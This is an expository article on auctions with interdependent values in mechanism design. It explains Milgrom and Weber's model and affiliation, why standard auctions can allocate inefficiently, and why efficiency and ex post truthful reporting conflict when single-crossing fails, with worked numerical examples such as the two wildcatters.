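# Interdependent values in mechanism design: when efficient allocation and truthful bidding conflict

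## What is an auction with interdependent values, and what counts as truthful?

An auction has interdependent values when an item's value to one bidder depends on facts that only other bidders know. Oil leases are the textbook example. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract, and one of them has run a geological test whose result bears on the tract's value to all of them. The subject belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a sale or collective decision when participants hold private information and use it to their own advantage.

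Auction theory began with the simpler case in which bidders know their own values, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Later that decade, Robert Wilson studied the opposite extreme, an item with one unknown value that is the same for every bidder. Most real auctions combine the two, according to *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020). Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, built the model that covers the combination, and later work mostly starts from it. A seller who wants the item to go to whoever values it most has a harder job in this model than in Vickrey's, because the information needed to identify that bidder is spread among the bidders, and some of them may gain by misreporting their share of it. Whether payments can remove the incentive to misreport depends largely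 on single-crossing, roughly the condition that a bidder's information affects that bidder's own value more than it affects a rival's.

### The model

One item is for sale to n bidders. Bidder i has a signal s_i, a number that summarizes what i privately knows, such as a test result, an appraisal, or a degree of liking. The list of all signals is s, and the list without i's signal is s_-i. A valuation function v_i(s_1, ..., s_n) gives bidder i's value for the item based on everyone's signals. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) makes the usual assumptions that values are never negative, that a higher signal never lowers anyone's value, and that the valuation functions are public although the signals are private. The auctioneer therefore knows how firm 2's profit would respond to firm 1's test result, but does not know the result.

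All the bidders' signals together may not determine what the item is worth. Milgrom and Weber's model also includes variables that no bidder observes, such as the future price of the mineral. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, account for this remaining uncertainty by defining v_i as the expected value given all the signals, and v_i has the same meaning here.

A bidder who wins and pays p gets a payoff of v_i(s) − p, and one who loses and pays nothing gets zero. Economists call such preferences quasilinear, meaning that money adds to or subtracts from the value of the item. Bidders are also risk-neutral, so a 50% chance of winning the item is worth half its value.

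Eden and colleagues give an example, adapted from Dasgupta and Maskin, in which two firms bid for an oil tract. Oil sells at 4 a unit, and extracting it costs firm 1 1 a unit and firm 2 2 a unit. Firm 1 has tested the tract and expects s_1 units. The tract is therefore worth v_1 = 3s_1 to firm 1 and v_2 = 2s_1 to firm 2, so firm 2's value depends entirely on firm 1's private estimate.

Milgrom and Weber concede in a footnote that representing everything a bidder knows by one number is a substantive assumption. Dasgupta and Maskin think it is a strong assumption that even the bidders know one another's valuation functions, let alone that the auctioneer does. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (2021) drops the assumption that these functions are public and treats v_i as also part of bidder i's private information.

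### Private, common and interdependent values

Values are private when each v_i depends on s_i alone. Rasmusen (2006), in *Overheads for Chapter 13 (Auctions) of Games and Information*, says that a bidder with a private value can learn nothing about it from knowing the other bidders' values. Milgrom and Weber think non-durable consumer goods come closest to this case, since the pleasure of consuming them is personal.

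A mineral tract sits near the other end. The ore in the ground is the same whoever digs it up, and so, roughly, is the price it will fetch. The bidders share one value and differ only in their estimates of it. This is a pure common value. "Interdependent values" covers every case in which some bidder's value depends on another bidder's signal, with the pure common value as the extreme. (Usage varies. Dasgupta and Maskin write "common values" for the whole class.)

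A painting can fall anywhere in between. For private values to fit, Milgrom and Weber note, the buyer must have no thought of reselling at some unknown price, must take no pleasure in owning what rivals admire, and must be sure that the work is authentic. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2013), in *Optimal and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design with Interdependent Values*, use a formula that captures the resale motive:

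v_i(s) = s_i + β × (the sum of the other bidders' signals), with β between 0 and 1.

Here s_i is the bidder's own liking for the painting, and β measures how much other bidders' liking affects its resale price. Values are private when β = 0 and the same for everyone when β = 1. If β = ½ and three collectors have signals of 10, 6 and 2, their values are 14, 12 and 10. None of them could work out their own value from their own signal alone.

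Interdependent values are different from correlated signals, and either can occur without the other. Dworczak, in *Auctions with Correlated and Interdependent Values*, calls values interdependent when my valuation depends on another bidder's appraisal, and signals correlated when my signal is statistically related to theirs. Goldner (2023), in *Interdependent Values I*, mentions the wallet game, in which the prize is the total of what all the bidders hold, v_i = s_1 + ... + s_n. If two strangers each look into their own wallet and then bid for the combined contents, I can't infer how much you have from what I have, but your cash is part of the prize I'm bidding for. The reverse happens with a painting that nobody will ever resell. A collector who finds it very beautiful may reasonably expect others to like it too, but their liking it adds nothing to the collector's own enjoyment.

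| | Private values | Interdependent values |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent signals** | A perishable delicacy, with bidders whose tastes are unrelated | The wallet game between strangers |
| **Correlated signals** | A painting nobody will resell, whose beauty tends to strike everyone alike | A mineral tract, where every estimate is the true amount plus an error |

Milgrom and Weber's theorems assume affiliation, a strong form of positive correlation among signals, so they concern the rows of the table as well as the columns. The conflict between efficiency and truthful reporting comes from the columns. Correlation changes what a bidder expects rivals to know, but not what the item is worth to that bidder once all the signals are known.

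### Why bidding one's value works, and when it stops working

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose values are private and the item is worth 10 to a bidder. Let p be the highest bid among the rivals. A bid of 10 wins whenever p is below 10, for a gain of 10 − p, and loses whenever p is above 10. Bidding 8 instead changes the result only if p is between 8 and 10, in which case the bidder misses a gain. Bidding 12 changes it only if p is between 10 and 12, in which case the bidder wins but pays more than 10. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do. This argument holds for every p, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, however the rivals behave. When all bidders follow it, the bidder with the highest value wins and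 pays the second-highest value.

Milgrom and Weber stress that the argument needs each bidder to know the value of the object, and that it generally fails for mineral rights or for art that the buyer will later resell. A collector whose value is s_1 + ½s_2 but who sees only s_1 can't follow the instruction "bid your value".

The bidder can of course bid an estimate, but the auction may then pick the wrong winner. Dasgupta and Maskin show this with three buyers whose values are

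v_1 = s_1 + ½s_2 + ¼s_3, v_2 = s_2 + ¼s_1 + ½s_3, v_3 = s_3.

Let s_1 and s_2 both equal 1. If s_3 is 0.8, the values of buyers 1 and 2 are 1.70 and 1.65, so the item should go to buyer 1. If s_3 is 1.2, their values are 1.80 and 1.85, so it should go to buyer 2. For signals near these, buyer 3 never has the highest value, but s_3 determines which of the other two does. The sealed bids of buyers 1 and 2 can depend only on s_1 and s_2, so which of them bids higher cannot depend on s_3.

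Bidders who rely on estimates also face the winner's curse. Suppose a tract is really worth 10 and each bidder's estimate is 8, 10 or 12 with equal chance, independently of the others. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of two averages about 10.9, and the highest of three about 11.3. If the most optimistic bidder wins, then on average the winner has overestimated and would lose money by paying the full estimate. Winning reveals that the rivals' estimates were lower. Wilson worked out how far rational bidders in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, should lower their bids to allow for this. Not everyone does so in practice. Milgrom and Weber cite three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who blamed the curse for the oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s. With private values there is no such curse, because the winner learns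 nothing from a rival's low bid about what the item is worth to the winner.

### Reporting signals instead of bids

Bidders who cannot state their values can still report their signals. In a direct mechanism, each bidder i reports a signal r_i, which may differ from the true signal s_i. The auctioneer puts the reports into the public valuation functions to compute every bidder's value, then applies two rules fixed in advance. The allocation rule gives x_i(r), the probability that bidder i receives the item, and the payment rule gives p_i(r), the amount bidder i pays. By the revelation principle, we can consider only direct mechanisms without losing generality, because a direct mechanism with truthful reports can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of another format.

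Bidder i's utility is then

x_i(r) v_i(s) − p_i(r).

The reports r determine who wins and who pays, but the item's value depends on the true signals s. Most of what follows arises because r can differ from s.

Welfare is the value of the item to whoever receives it. Payments don't affect welfare, because they only move money between bidder and seller. A mechanism is efficient, or first best, if at every combination of signals the item goes to a bidder whose value is at least as high as everyone else's. With a pure common value, any winner is efficient, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observes, so efficiency restricts who should win only when the item is worth more to some bidders than to others.

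### Three meanings of "truthful"

A mechanism is truthful if each bidder does best by reporting honestly. Definitions of truthfulness differ in what they assume about the other bidders.

- **Dominant-strategy truthfulness.** Honesty is best for bidder i at every combination of true signals and whatever the others report. For all s, r_-i and r_i: x_i(s_i, r_-i) v_i(s) − p_i(s_i, r_-i) ≥ x_i(r_i, r_-i) v_i(s) − p_i(r_i, r_-i).
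- **Ex post truthfulness.** Honesty is best at every combination of true signals, provided the others report theirs honestly. The inequality is the same, with s_-i in place of r_-i.
- **Bayesian truthfulness.** Honesty is best on average, given the bidder's beliefs about the others' signals and provided they are honest. The ex post inequality has to hold only in expectation over s_-i.

Each condition implies the next. An inequality that holds for all reports by the others also holds for their honest reports, and an inequality that holds at every s_-i also holds on average. The converses do not hold. For example, a first-price auction has an equilibrium only in the Bayesian sense, because a bidder's best bid depends on beliefs about the rivals, and a winner who later sees the losing bids will wish to have bid just above the highest of them.

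Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen note that the dominant-strategy and ex post conditions coincide under private values. If v_i does not depend on s_-i, it doesn't matter to bidder i whether the others' reports are true. It does matter under interdependence, because v_i then depends on the others' actual signals.

Suppose two collectors have values v_1 = s_1 + ½s_2 and v_2 = s_2 + ½s_1. Since v_1 − v_2 = ½(s_1 − s_2), the collector with the larger signal has the larger value. The auctioneer gives the painting to the collector who reports the larger signal and charges the winner one and a half times the loser's report. If collector 2 is honest, winning earns collector 1 s_1 + ½s_2 − 1½s_2 = s_1 − s_2. This is positive when s_1 > s_2 and negative when s_1 < s_2. An honest report wins in the first case and loses in the second, so collector 1 can't do better by lying. The same holds for collector 2,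 so the mechanism is efficient and ex post truthful.

Now suppose the true signals are 10 and 2, but collector 2 reports 8. If collector 1 honestly reports 10, the auctioneer computes a value of 14 for collector 1, who wins and pays 12. The painting is worth only 11 to collector 1, who loses 1 and could have avoided the loss by reporting less than 8. Honesty can also hurt collector 1 when collector 2 underreports. If the true signals are 4 and 6 and collector 2 reports 4.4, collector 1 loses the auction by reporting honestly, but could have reported 5 and bought a painting worth 7 for 6.6.

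No other pricing rule fixes this. Suppose losers pay nothing. The winner's price can depend only on the rival's report r_2, since otherwise collector 1 would choose whichever winning report had the lowest price. For honesty to be dominant, collector 1 must be indifferent about winning when s_1 equals r_2, so the price must equal r_2 + ½s_2. The auctioneer can't set this price because it depends on the true s_2, which the auctioneer never sees. An auction that picks the winner by lot and charges nothing is truthful in dominant strategies, but it doesn't use the bidders' information.

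Requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy can also reduce revenue. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give an example in which signals are 0 or 1, v_1 = s_1s_2 and v_2 = 0. Bidder 2 has no use for the item but holds half the information about its value to bidder 1. If a non-random mechanism charges bidder 1 a positive price when both report 1, bidder 1 pays for a worthless item whenever bidder 2's true signal is 0, and would do better to report 0. The seller must therefore collect nothing to keep honesty dominant without ever charging bidders more than the computed value.

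Researchers have therefore settled on the ex post notion, which Eden and colleagues call the strongest one relevant to interdependent values. From here on, "truthful" without qualification means ex post truthful. Researchers normally add a participation condition, x_i(s) v_i(s) − p_i(s) ≥ 0 at every s, so that no truthful bidder loses money. Under both conditions, no bidder would regret taking part or reporting truthfully, even if all the signals became public after the sale. The conditions also rule out the winner's curse, since the price never exceeds the winner's value given everyone's information.

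The ex post notion also has a practical advantage. Its definition uses no probabilities, so bidders need no beliefs about how signals are distributed, and the seller need not guess those beliefs. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen point out that this gain in robustness over the Bayesian notion is smaller when the valuation function itself depends on the distribution. The painting's valuation function is a plain sum, but the mineral tract's is the expected amount of ore given all the estimates, which nobody can compute without knowing how the estimates relate to the true amount.

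## What did Milgrom and Weber show, and when are standard auctions efficient?

Milgrom and Weber analyzed the auctions that sellers already use, rather than trying to design a truthful mechanism. They worked out how rational bidders would bid in these auctions when values are interdependent. Their equilibria are Bayesian, and their main results concern prices.

Milgrom and Weber assume that the bidders are symmetric. Each bidder's value is the same function of their own signal and their rivals' signals, and swapping signals among the rivals doesn't change it. Swapping any two bidders' signals also doesn't change the probability of that combination of signals. As before, a higher signal never lowers anyone's value. The painting formula meets these conditions, but the oil tract doesn't, because it is worth 3s_1 to one firm and 2s_1 to the other.

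### Affiliation

The remaining assumption is affiliation. Let z and z' be two possible combinations of signals. Write z∨z' for the combination that takes the larger entry in each position, z∧z' for the one that takes the smaller, and f for the probability (or density) of a combination. The signals are affiliated if, for every z and z',

f(z∨z') f(z∧z') ≥ f(z) f(z').

Suppose two collectors each find a painting either dull (low) or beautiful (high), with these probabilities:

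| | Collector 2 low | Collector 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **Collector 1 low** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Collector 1 high** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Take z = (high, low) and z' = (low, high). Then z∨z' is (high, high) and z∧z' is (low, low), and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 exceeds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For any other pair, one combination is at least as high as the other in both positions, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The signals are therefore affiliated. A collector who finds the painting beautiful thinks there is an 80% chance that the other finds it beautiful too, while one who finds it dull thinks there is a 20% chance that the other finds it beautiful. If all four entries were 0.25, the signals would be independent and the two sides would be equal for every pair, so independent signals also count as affiliated.

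With two levels per signal, affiliation means that the correlation is not negative. With more levels, affiliation is stricter, and *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* describes it as a much stronger form of dependence than positive covariance. Suppose both collectors have a signal of 3 with probability 0.6, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) have probability 0.15 each, and the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) have probability 0.05 each. The correlation is about 0.77, but affiliation fails because 0.05 × 0.05 is less than 0.15 × 0.15. In *Affiliation, Equilibrium Existence and Revenue Ranking of Auctions*, de Castro considers the condition restrictive and thinks the usual intuition for it may mislead.

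Milgrom and Weber need signals to be affiliated so that a higher value of one never makes high values of the others less likely. The expected value of the item then never falls when a bidder learns that any signal is higher.

### The second-price auction

Let v(x, y) be the expected value of the item to a bidder whose own signal is x when the highest rival signal is y. Suppose every rival bids according to the rule b(y) = v(y, y). A bidder with signal x who beats a top rival with signal y gets an item worth v(x, y) on average and pays v(y, y). The difference is positive when y is below x and negative when y is above x. The bidder therefore wants to beat exactly those rivals whose signals are below x, and a bid of v(x, x) does that. If everyone else follows the rule, following it is a best reply, so

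b(x) = v(x, x)

is an equilibrium. Levin (2004), in *Auction Theory*, derives the same bid from the first-order condition for a maximum.

Each bidder bids what the item would be worth if the best rival had the same signal, because a small change in the bid matters only when the two are tied. This bid can differ a lot from the bidder's best estimate of the item's value. Suppose two collectors have values v_i = s_i + ½s_j, and their signals are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A collector with a signal of 8 expects the painting to be worth 8 + ½ × 5 = 10.5, but the equilibrium bid is 12. Raising the bid from 10.5 to 12 changes the outcome only when the rival's signal is between 7 and 8. The collector then wins a painting worth at least 11.5 and never pays more than its value. A collector with a signal of 2 expects a value of 4.5 but bids 3.

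### The English auction

In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. Milgrom and Weber model a variant used in Japan, in which each bidder holds down a button to stay in and cannot return after releasing it. Everyone sees the price at which each rival quits. With two bidders, this variant is equivalent to a second-price auction, since the sale ends as soon as one of them quits. With three or more, the remaining bidders can learn about the item's value from the prices at which others quit.

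Suppose the example has a third collector, and each collector's value is their own signal plus half the sum of the other two. In the sealed second-price auction, a collector with signal x assumes that the best rival also has x and that the third signal averages ½x, so they bid 1¾x. If the signals are 8, 7 and 1, the collector with signal 8 wins and pays the second-highest bid, 1¾ × 7 = 12.25, for a painting worth 8 + ½(7 + 1) = 12 to them.

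In the English auction, a collector with signal x at first plans to stay in until the price reaches 2x, the painting's value if all three collectors had that signal. The third collector therefore quits at 2, and the others infer a signal of 1. They now stay in until the price reaches 1½x + ½, the value if the remaining rival's signal equals their own. The collector with signal 7 quits at 11, and the winner pays 11 for a painting worth 12. The winner has no regrets, whatever the signals are, because the price always equals what the painting would have been worth to the winner if the winner's signal had matched the runner-up's.

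The English price was lower in this case, but it would have been 13.5 if the third signal had been 6. When the top two signals are 8 and 7, the third is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 7, and the English price averages 12.25, the same as the sealed price. If the signals are affiliated, the seller earns more on average from the English auction. The runner-up bases a sealed bid on an estimate of the third signal that assumes both top signals are 7. The winner's signal is actually 8, which under affiliation makes a high third signal more likely than the runner-up assumed. The English price depends on the actual third signal rather than on this estimate, which is too low on average.

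### Revenue and the linkage principle

Milgrom and Weber prove that, with risk-neutral bidders, the English auction raises at least as much revenue on average as the second-price auction, which raises at least as much as the first-price auction. The lecture notes *Auctions 3* give an example with two bidders. Each signal is X_i = S_i + T, where S_1, S_2 and T are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the item is worth ½(X_1 + X_2) to both bidders, or 1 on average. Bidders bid two thirds of their signal in the first-price auction, which earns the seller 7/9 on average, and their whole signal in the second-price auction, which earns the seller 5/6.

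The ranking follows from what is now called the linkage principle. Let W(z, x) be the average price paid by a winner who has signal x but bids as if it were z. In a first-price auction, W does not depend on x because the winner pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays a rival's bid, and rivals' bids tend to be higher when x is higher, so W rises with x. Optimal bidding determines how fast W rises with z, and this rate is the same in both formats at any signal where their average prices are equal. At any such signal, the average price therefore rises at least as fast with the winner's signal in the second-price auction as in the first-price auction. Since both formats have the same price at the lowest signal, the average price in the second-price auction is never lower.

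Publishing an expert appraisal links the price to one more affiliated variable and raises the average price in all three formats. A bad appraisal can lower the price of a particular lot, but a seller would gain nothing by publishing only the good ones, because rational bidders would take silence as a bad sign. Milgrom and Weber show that no reporting policy yields a higher average price than always publishing. The ranking of first-price and second-price auctions is less robust and can fail if bidders are risk-averse.

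### When the highest signal is not the highest value

In all of these equilibria, bids rise with signals, so the bidder with the highest signal wins the item. The revenue theorems hold whether or not that bidder also has the highest value.

If v_i = s_i + ½s_j and the signals are 8 and 6, the values are 11 and 10, the bids are 12 and 9, and the collector who values the painting more wins. If each collector instead cares twice as much about the other's opinion as about their own, then v_i = s_i + 2s_j, and the values are 8 + 12 = 20 and 6 + 16 = 22. The equilibrium bid is three times the signal, so the bids are 24 and 18, and the painting goes to the collector who values it less.

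Neither collector has made a mistake. The winner pays 18 for a painting worth 20, and the loser would have had to pay more than 24 for one worth 22. The example also satisfies every assumption of the 1982 model. In general, with two collectors and a weight of β on the other's signal,

v_1 − v_2 = (1 − β)(s_1 − s_2),

so the higher signal goes with the higher value if β is below 1 and with the lower value if β is above 1.

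In *Second Best Efficiency and the English Auction*, Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci (2009) use the same valuation functions, with signals between 0 and 1, and call the result the worst possible allocation. If the signals are independent and uniform, the higher one averages 2/3 and the lower one 1/3. Average welfare is then 4/3 in the symmetric equilibrium, compared with 3/2 if a coin toss decided the winner and 5/3 if the collector with the higher value always won.

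They also warn against relying on the symmetric equilibrium, because the auction has better equilibria and no natural criterion for choosing among them. For example, let collector 1 bid s_1 + 2 and collector 2 bid s_2. Collector 1 always wins, pays s_2 and gains s_1 + s_2. Collector 2 could win only by paying s_1 + 2 for a painting worth s_2 + 2s_1, and would never profit from that. Neither gains by deviating, and average welfare is 3/2. However, the collectors would somehow have to agree on which of them adds the 2.

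The welfare a second-price auction achieves thus depends on what the signals reveal, even among symmetric bidders. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction*, let the seller choose the information that bidders receive about their values. They construct independent signals such that the bidder with the highest signal always has the highest value. The auction then has an efficient equilibrium in which the seller's expected revenue equals total expected welfare. When the seller can choose any information structure, the possible outcomes range from full efficiency down to the average welfare from always giving the item to the bidder with the lowest value.

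### Unequal bidders

Dasgupta and Maskin observe that efficiency had received little attention in this literature for two reasons. Many papers assumed a pure common value, so the outcome was efficient whoever won. The few that let values differ almost always assumed symmetric bidders, in which case the highest-value bidder wins a standard auction. The example with v_i = s_i + 2s_j shows that symmetry is not quite enough to guarantee this. Standard auctions are efficient when bidders are symmetric and each bidder's own signal affects her value more than a rival's signal does.

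Without symmetry, the first-price auction can be inefficient even when values are private. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which buyer 1's value lies between 0 and 1 and buyer 2's lies between 0 and 10. Buyer 2 never needs to bid more than buyer 1's highest bid, so in equilibrium buyer 2 bids the same amount when its value is 10 as buyer 1 does when its value is 1. If buyer 2's value is slightly less than 10, it bids slightly less and loses to buyer 1 when buyer 1's value is 1.

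Resale after the auction may not correct an inefficient allocation. Maskin's *Auctions and Efficiency* gives an example in which it does so only half the time. The winner's value is 1, and the winner believes that the loser's value is uniform between 0 and 2. A resale price of p earns the winner ½(2 − p)(p − 1) on average, which is greatest at p = 1½. The loser refuses this price if their value is between 1 and 1½, although the item is worth more to them than to the winner.

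The second-price auction is efficient with unequal bidders when values are private, but it can be inefficient when values are interdependent, as in the earlier three-buyer example. Krishna (2009) concludes in *Auction Theory* that none of the common auction forms is efficient in general under interdependence. Even the English auction, which passes information between bidders, is efficient only under further conditions when bidders are unequal.

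An auctioneer who asks bidders for their signals can compute who should win, but the item can still go to the wrong bidder when signals affect some bidders' values more than others'. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Price of Anarchy of Simple Auctions with Interdependent Values*, study auctions that give the item to the bidder with the highest computed value. Suppose there are twelve bidders, all with signals of 1. Bidder 1's value is the sum of all the signals plus a tiny amount, bidder 2's is slightly more than 2 plus that amount, and each of the others values the item at their own signal. The signals of bidders 1 and 2 are public. The other ten can never win, because bidder 1 always has a higher value, so they lose nothing by reporting 0. If they all do, bidder 1's computed value falls to about 2, just below bidder 2's, and the item goes to bidder 2, who values it at about 2, instead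 of bidder 1, who values it at about 12. Honest reporting by the ten would also be an equilibrium, but they would be no better off in it.

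## Why can efficiency and truthful reporting conflict?

When each collector's value is v_i = s_i + 2s_j, the second-price auction sells the painting to the collector who values it less. With these values, no truthful mechanism can always sell it to the collector who values it more, whatever payments it uses. The proof takes only two inequalities.

### Why a higher value cannot lower the chance of winning

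Fix the other bidders' signals, suppose the others report them honestly, and leave them out of the notation, so that x_i(s_i), p_i(s_i) and v_i(s_i) are bidder i's chance of winning, payment and value. Now take two signals that i might have, s_i and s_i'. A bidder with the first must not gain by reporting the second, and a bidder with the second must not gain by reporting the first:

x_i(s_i) v_i(s_i) − p_i(s_i) ≥ x_i(s_i') v_i(s_i) − p_i(s_i')

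x_i(s_i') v_i(s_i') − p_i(s_i') ≥ x_i(s_i) v_i(s_i') − p_i(s_i)

Add the two lines. Both payments appear on both sides, so they cancel, and the rest rearranges to

(x_i(s_i) − x_i(s_i')) (v_i(s_i) − v_i(s_i')) ≥ 0.

If the item is worth more to i at s_i than at s_i', then i's chance of winning must be at least as high at s_i. An allocation rule with this property is called monotone. Changing the payments can't relax this requirement, because they cancel out.

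Goldner arranges the same two constraints in a way that shows what goes wrong. Let s_i be the signal with the higher value, and let Δx and Δp be the changes in i's chance of winning and in i's payment when the report moves from s_i' up to s_i. Then

v_i(s_i') Δx ≤ Δp ≤ v_i(s_i) Δx.

If the higher report wins more often, the extra charge must be low enough for the high-value bidder to accept and high enough to deter the low-value bidder from exaggerating, and some charges meet both conditions. If the higher report wins less often, Δx is negative and the bidder needs compensation for the lost chance of winning. The high-value bidder then needs more compensation than it takes to tempt the low-value bidder to exaggerate, so no payment gets both to report truthfully.

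In the example with v_i = s_i + 2s_j, suppose collector 2's signal is 6. If collector 1's signal is 5, the values are 17 and 16, so collector 1 should win. If collector 1's signal is 8, the values are 20 and 22, so collector 2 should win. The higher signal raises collector 1's own value from 17 to 20 but, under the efficient rule, lowers collector 1's chance of winning from one to zero.

The inequality does not restrict how i's chance of winning differs between two signals that give i the same value. Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, work out what this allows when a bidder's value is convex in the bidder's own signal and never falls as that signal rises. For example, if v_i is the largest of all the signals, i's signal doesn't affect v_i until it exceeds the highest rival signal. While the value is flat, i's chance of winning may rise and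 fall freely. Once the value starts to rise, the chance must never fall, and it must be at least as high as it was anywhere on the flat part. Eden and colleagues state the simpler condition that the chance of winning never falls as the signal rises, which is necessary only if the value always rises with the signal.

### Payments that make a monotone rule truthful

Monotonicity is also sufficient. Roger Myerson proved this for private values in 1981, a result known as Myerson's lemma. In *Optimal and robust mechanism design with interdependent values*, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen extended this lemma and other private-value results to interdependent values. Loiseau, Mauras and Xu (2026), in *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence*, drop the assumption that a higher signal never lowers a value. That assumption fits poorly when bidders have opposite tastes, or when signals describe qualities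 with no natural order.

Their payments work as follows. List bidder i's possible signals in order of i's value, from lowest to highest. At each step up the list, i's chance of winning rises by some amount, possibly zero. Price that increase at the value i has at that step, and charge i the sum of all the steps up to the reported one. Suppose a bidder has three possible signals:

| Report | Value | Chance of winning | Payment |
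|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| **Middle** | 7 | 0.5 | 0.8 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.9 |
| **High** | 10 | 1 | 2.9 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.9 |

A bidder whose true value is 7 gains 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 = 0.6 by reporting "low", gains the same 0.6 by reporting "middle", and loses 0.9 by reporting "high". The first step up is priced at 4, which is below the bidder's value, the second at 7, which equals it, and the third at 10, which is above it. An honest bidder buys every step priced at or below their value and none priced above it, so no other report does better and no honest bidder loses money.

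With a continuous signal that starts at 0, the sum becomes

p_i(s_i) = x_i(s_i) v_i(s_i) − ∫ x_i(z) (∂v_i/∂z) dz, with z running from 0 to s_i.

Goyal and Narayanan prove that in their model truthful payments must have this form, apart from an amount that doesn't depend on i's report. If the rule uses no lottery, i's chance of winning jumps from zero to one at a single signal, and the winner pays what the item would have been worth to them at that signal. In the earlier auction with v_i = s_i + ½s_j, the winner paid this price, which was one and a half times the loser's report.

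Other notions of truthfulness lead to related conditions. Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci consider Bayesian truthfulness when signals are independent and each value is a sum of separate terms, one for each signal. An allocation rule is feasible if and only if each bidder's average chance of winning, over the rivals' possible signals, never falls as the bidder's own signal rises. Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, use a stronger notion, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others report. They find that monotonicity is no longer enough and that a second condition, which they call screenability, is also needed.

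Monotonicity constrains how i's chance of winning changes with i's own value, but efficiency depends on how i's value compares with everyone else's. With private values, the two requirements are compatible, because a rise in s_i doesn't change the rivals' values and can only improve i's position. With interdependent values, a rise in s_i can raise a rival's value by more than it raises i's.

### Two wildcatters

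Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the conflict with two wildcatters, independent prospectors who compete for the right to drill for oil. As in the earlier tract example, oil sells at 4 a unit and only firm 1 has tested the tract, but drilling now has a fixed cost as well. Firm 1 pays 1 to set up and 2 for each unit it extracts. Firm 2 pays 2 to set up and 1 a unit. If firm 1 expects s_1 units of oil, then

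v_1 = (4 − 2)s_1 − 1 = 2s_1 − 1 and v_2 = (4 − 1)s_1 − 2 = 3s_1 − 2.

If s_1 is below ½, neither firm can make a profit. Between ½ and 1, the tract is worth more to firm 1 because its fixed cost is lower. Above 1, it is worth more to firm 2 because its lower cost per unit outweighs its higher fixed cost.

The auctioneer therefore needs to know s_1, and only firm 1 can supply it. Let R(r) be the net amount the auctioneer pays firm 1 after a report of r, so R(r) is negative if firm 1 pays the auctioneer. Consider two possible test results, 0.8 and 1.5.

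- If the result is 1.5, an honest firm 1 gives up the tract and receives R(1.5). By reporting 0.8 it would get a tract worth 2, plus R(0.8). Honesty requires R(1.5) − R(0.8) to be at least 2.
- If the result is 0.8, an honest firm 1 gets a tract worth 0.6, plus R(0.8). By reporting 1.5 it would receive R(1.5) instead. Honesty requires R(1.5) − R(0.8) to be at most 0.6.

No payments give firm 1 a reason to report truthfully both when its reserve is large and when it is small. Suppose the auctioneer offers firm 1 a reward of 2 for conceding the tract. Firm 1 will then report a large reserve truthfully, but it will also claim a large reserve when the reserve is small, because 2 is more than the 0.6 it could earn by drilling. With a reward of 1, firm 1 would misreport in both cases. It would hide a large reserve, since drilling it earns 2, and would still claim a large one when the reserve is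 small, since 1 is more than 0.6.

A larger reserve makes the drilling rights more valuable to firm 1, but the efficient allocation then gives them to firm 2. The conflict remains even if the results are closer together. At 1.01 and 0.99, the difference in payments would have to be at least 1.02 and at most 0.98, which is impossible.

The conflict depends on which firm did the test. Suppose firm 2 had tested the tract instead, with all costs unchanged. The auctioneer could then offer firm 2 the tract at a price of 1, and give it to firm 1 if firm 2 declined and reported a reserve above ½. The tract is worth more than 1 to firm 2 if and only if the reserve exceeds one unit, so firm 2 would buy exactly when it should.

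Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci credit the impossibility in the wildcatter case to Maskin's 1992 essay *Auctions and Privatization*. They find the same structure in the sale of a monopoly licence. The incumbent has no set-up cost but a high unit cost, and it alone knows the size of the market. Potential entrants have set-up costs but lower unit costs. A larger market raises the licence's value to the incumbent, but raises its value to an entrant more.

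### Single-crossing

Single-crossing rules this pattern out. Dasgupta and Maskin use a local form, which applies only where bidders tie for the highest value. It requires that, for all i and j,

∂v_i/∂s_i > ∂v_j/∂s_i wherever v_i = v_j = the highest value of all.

The wildcatters tie at s_1 = 1, where an extra unit of oil adds 2 to firm 1's value and 3 to firm 2's, so the condition fails. Eden and colleagues follow Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen in using a global form of the condition, which requires ∂v_i/∂s_i ≥ ∂v_j/∂s_i at every combination of signals, not only at ties.

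Either form is sufficient to make efficiency and truthfulness compatible. Under the global form, i's lead over each rival never shrinks as s_i rises. If i has the highest value at one signal, i still has it at every higher signal, so the efficient rule is monotone, provided the auctioneer breaks ties in a fixed order. Under the local form, i's lead may shrink over some range of signals, but a rival could overtake i only after tying with i for the highest value, and at any such tie i's value is rising faster. The condition gets its name because i's value can cross above the others as s_i rises, but never crosses back once it is highest.

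The global form is stronger than efficiency requires. For example, let v_1 = s_1 + 10 and v_2 = 2s_1, with s_1 between 0 and 5. As s_1 rises, bidder 2's value grows twice as fast as bidder 1's but stays below it, so the efficient rule always gives the item to bidder 1 and needs no information. The local form holds because the two values are never equal.

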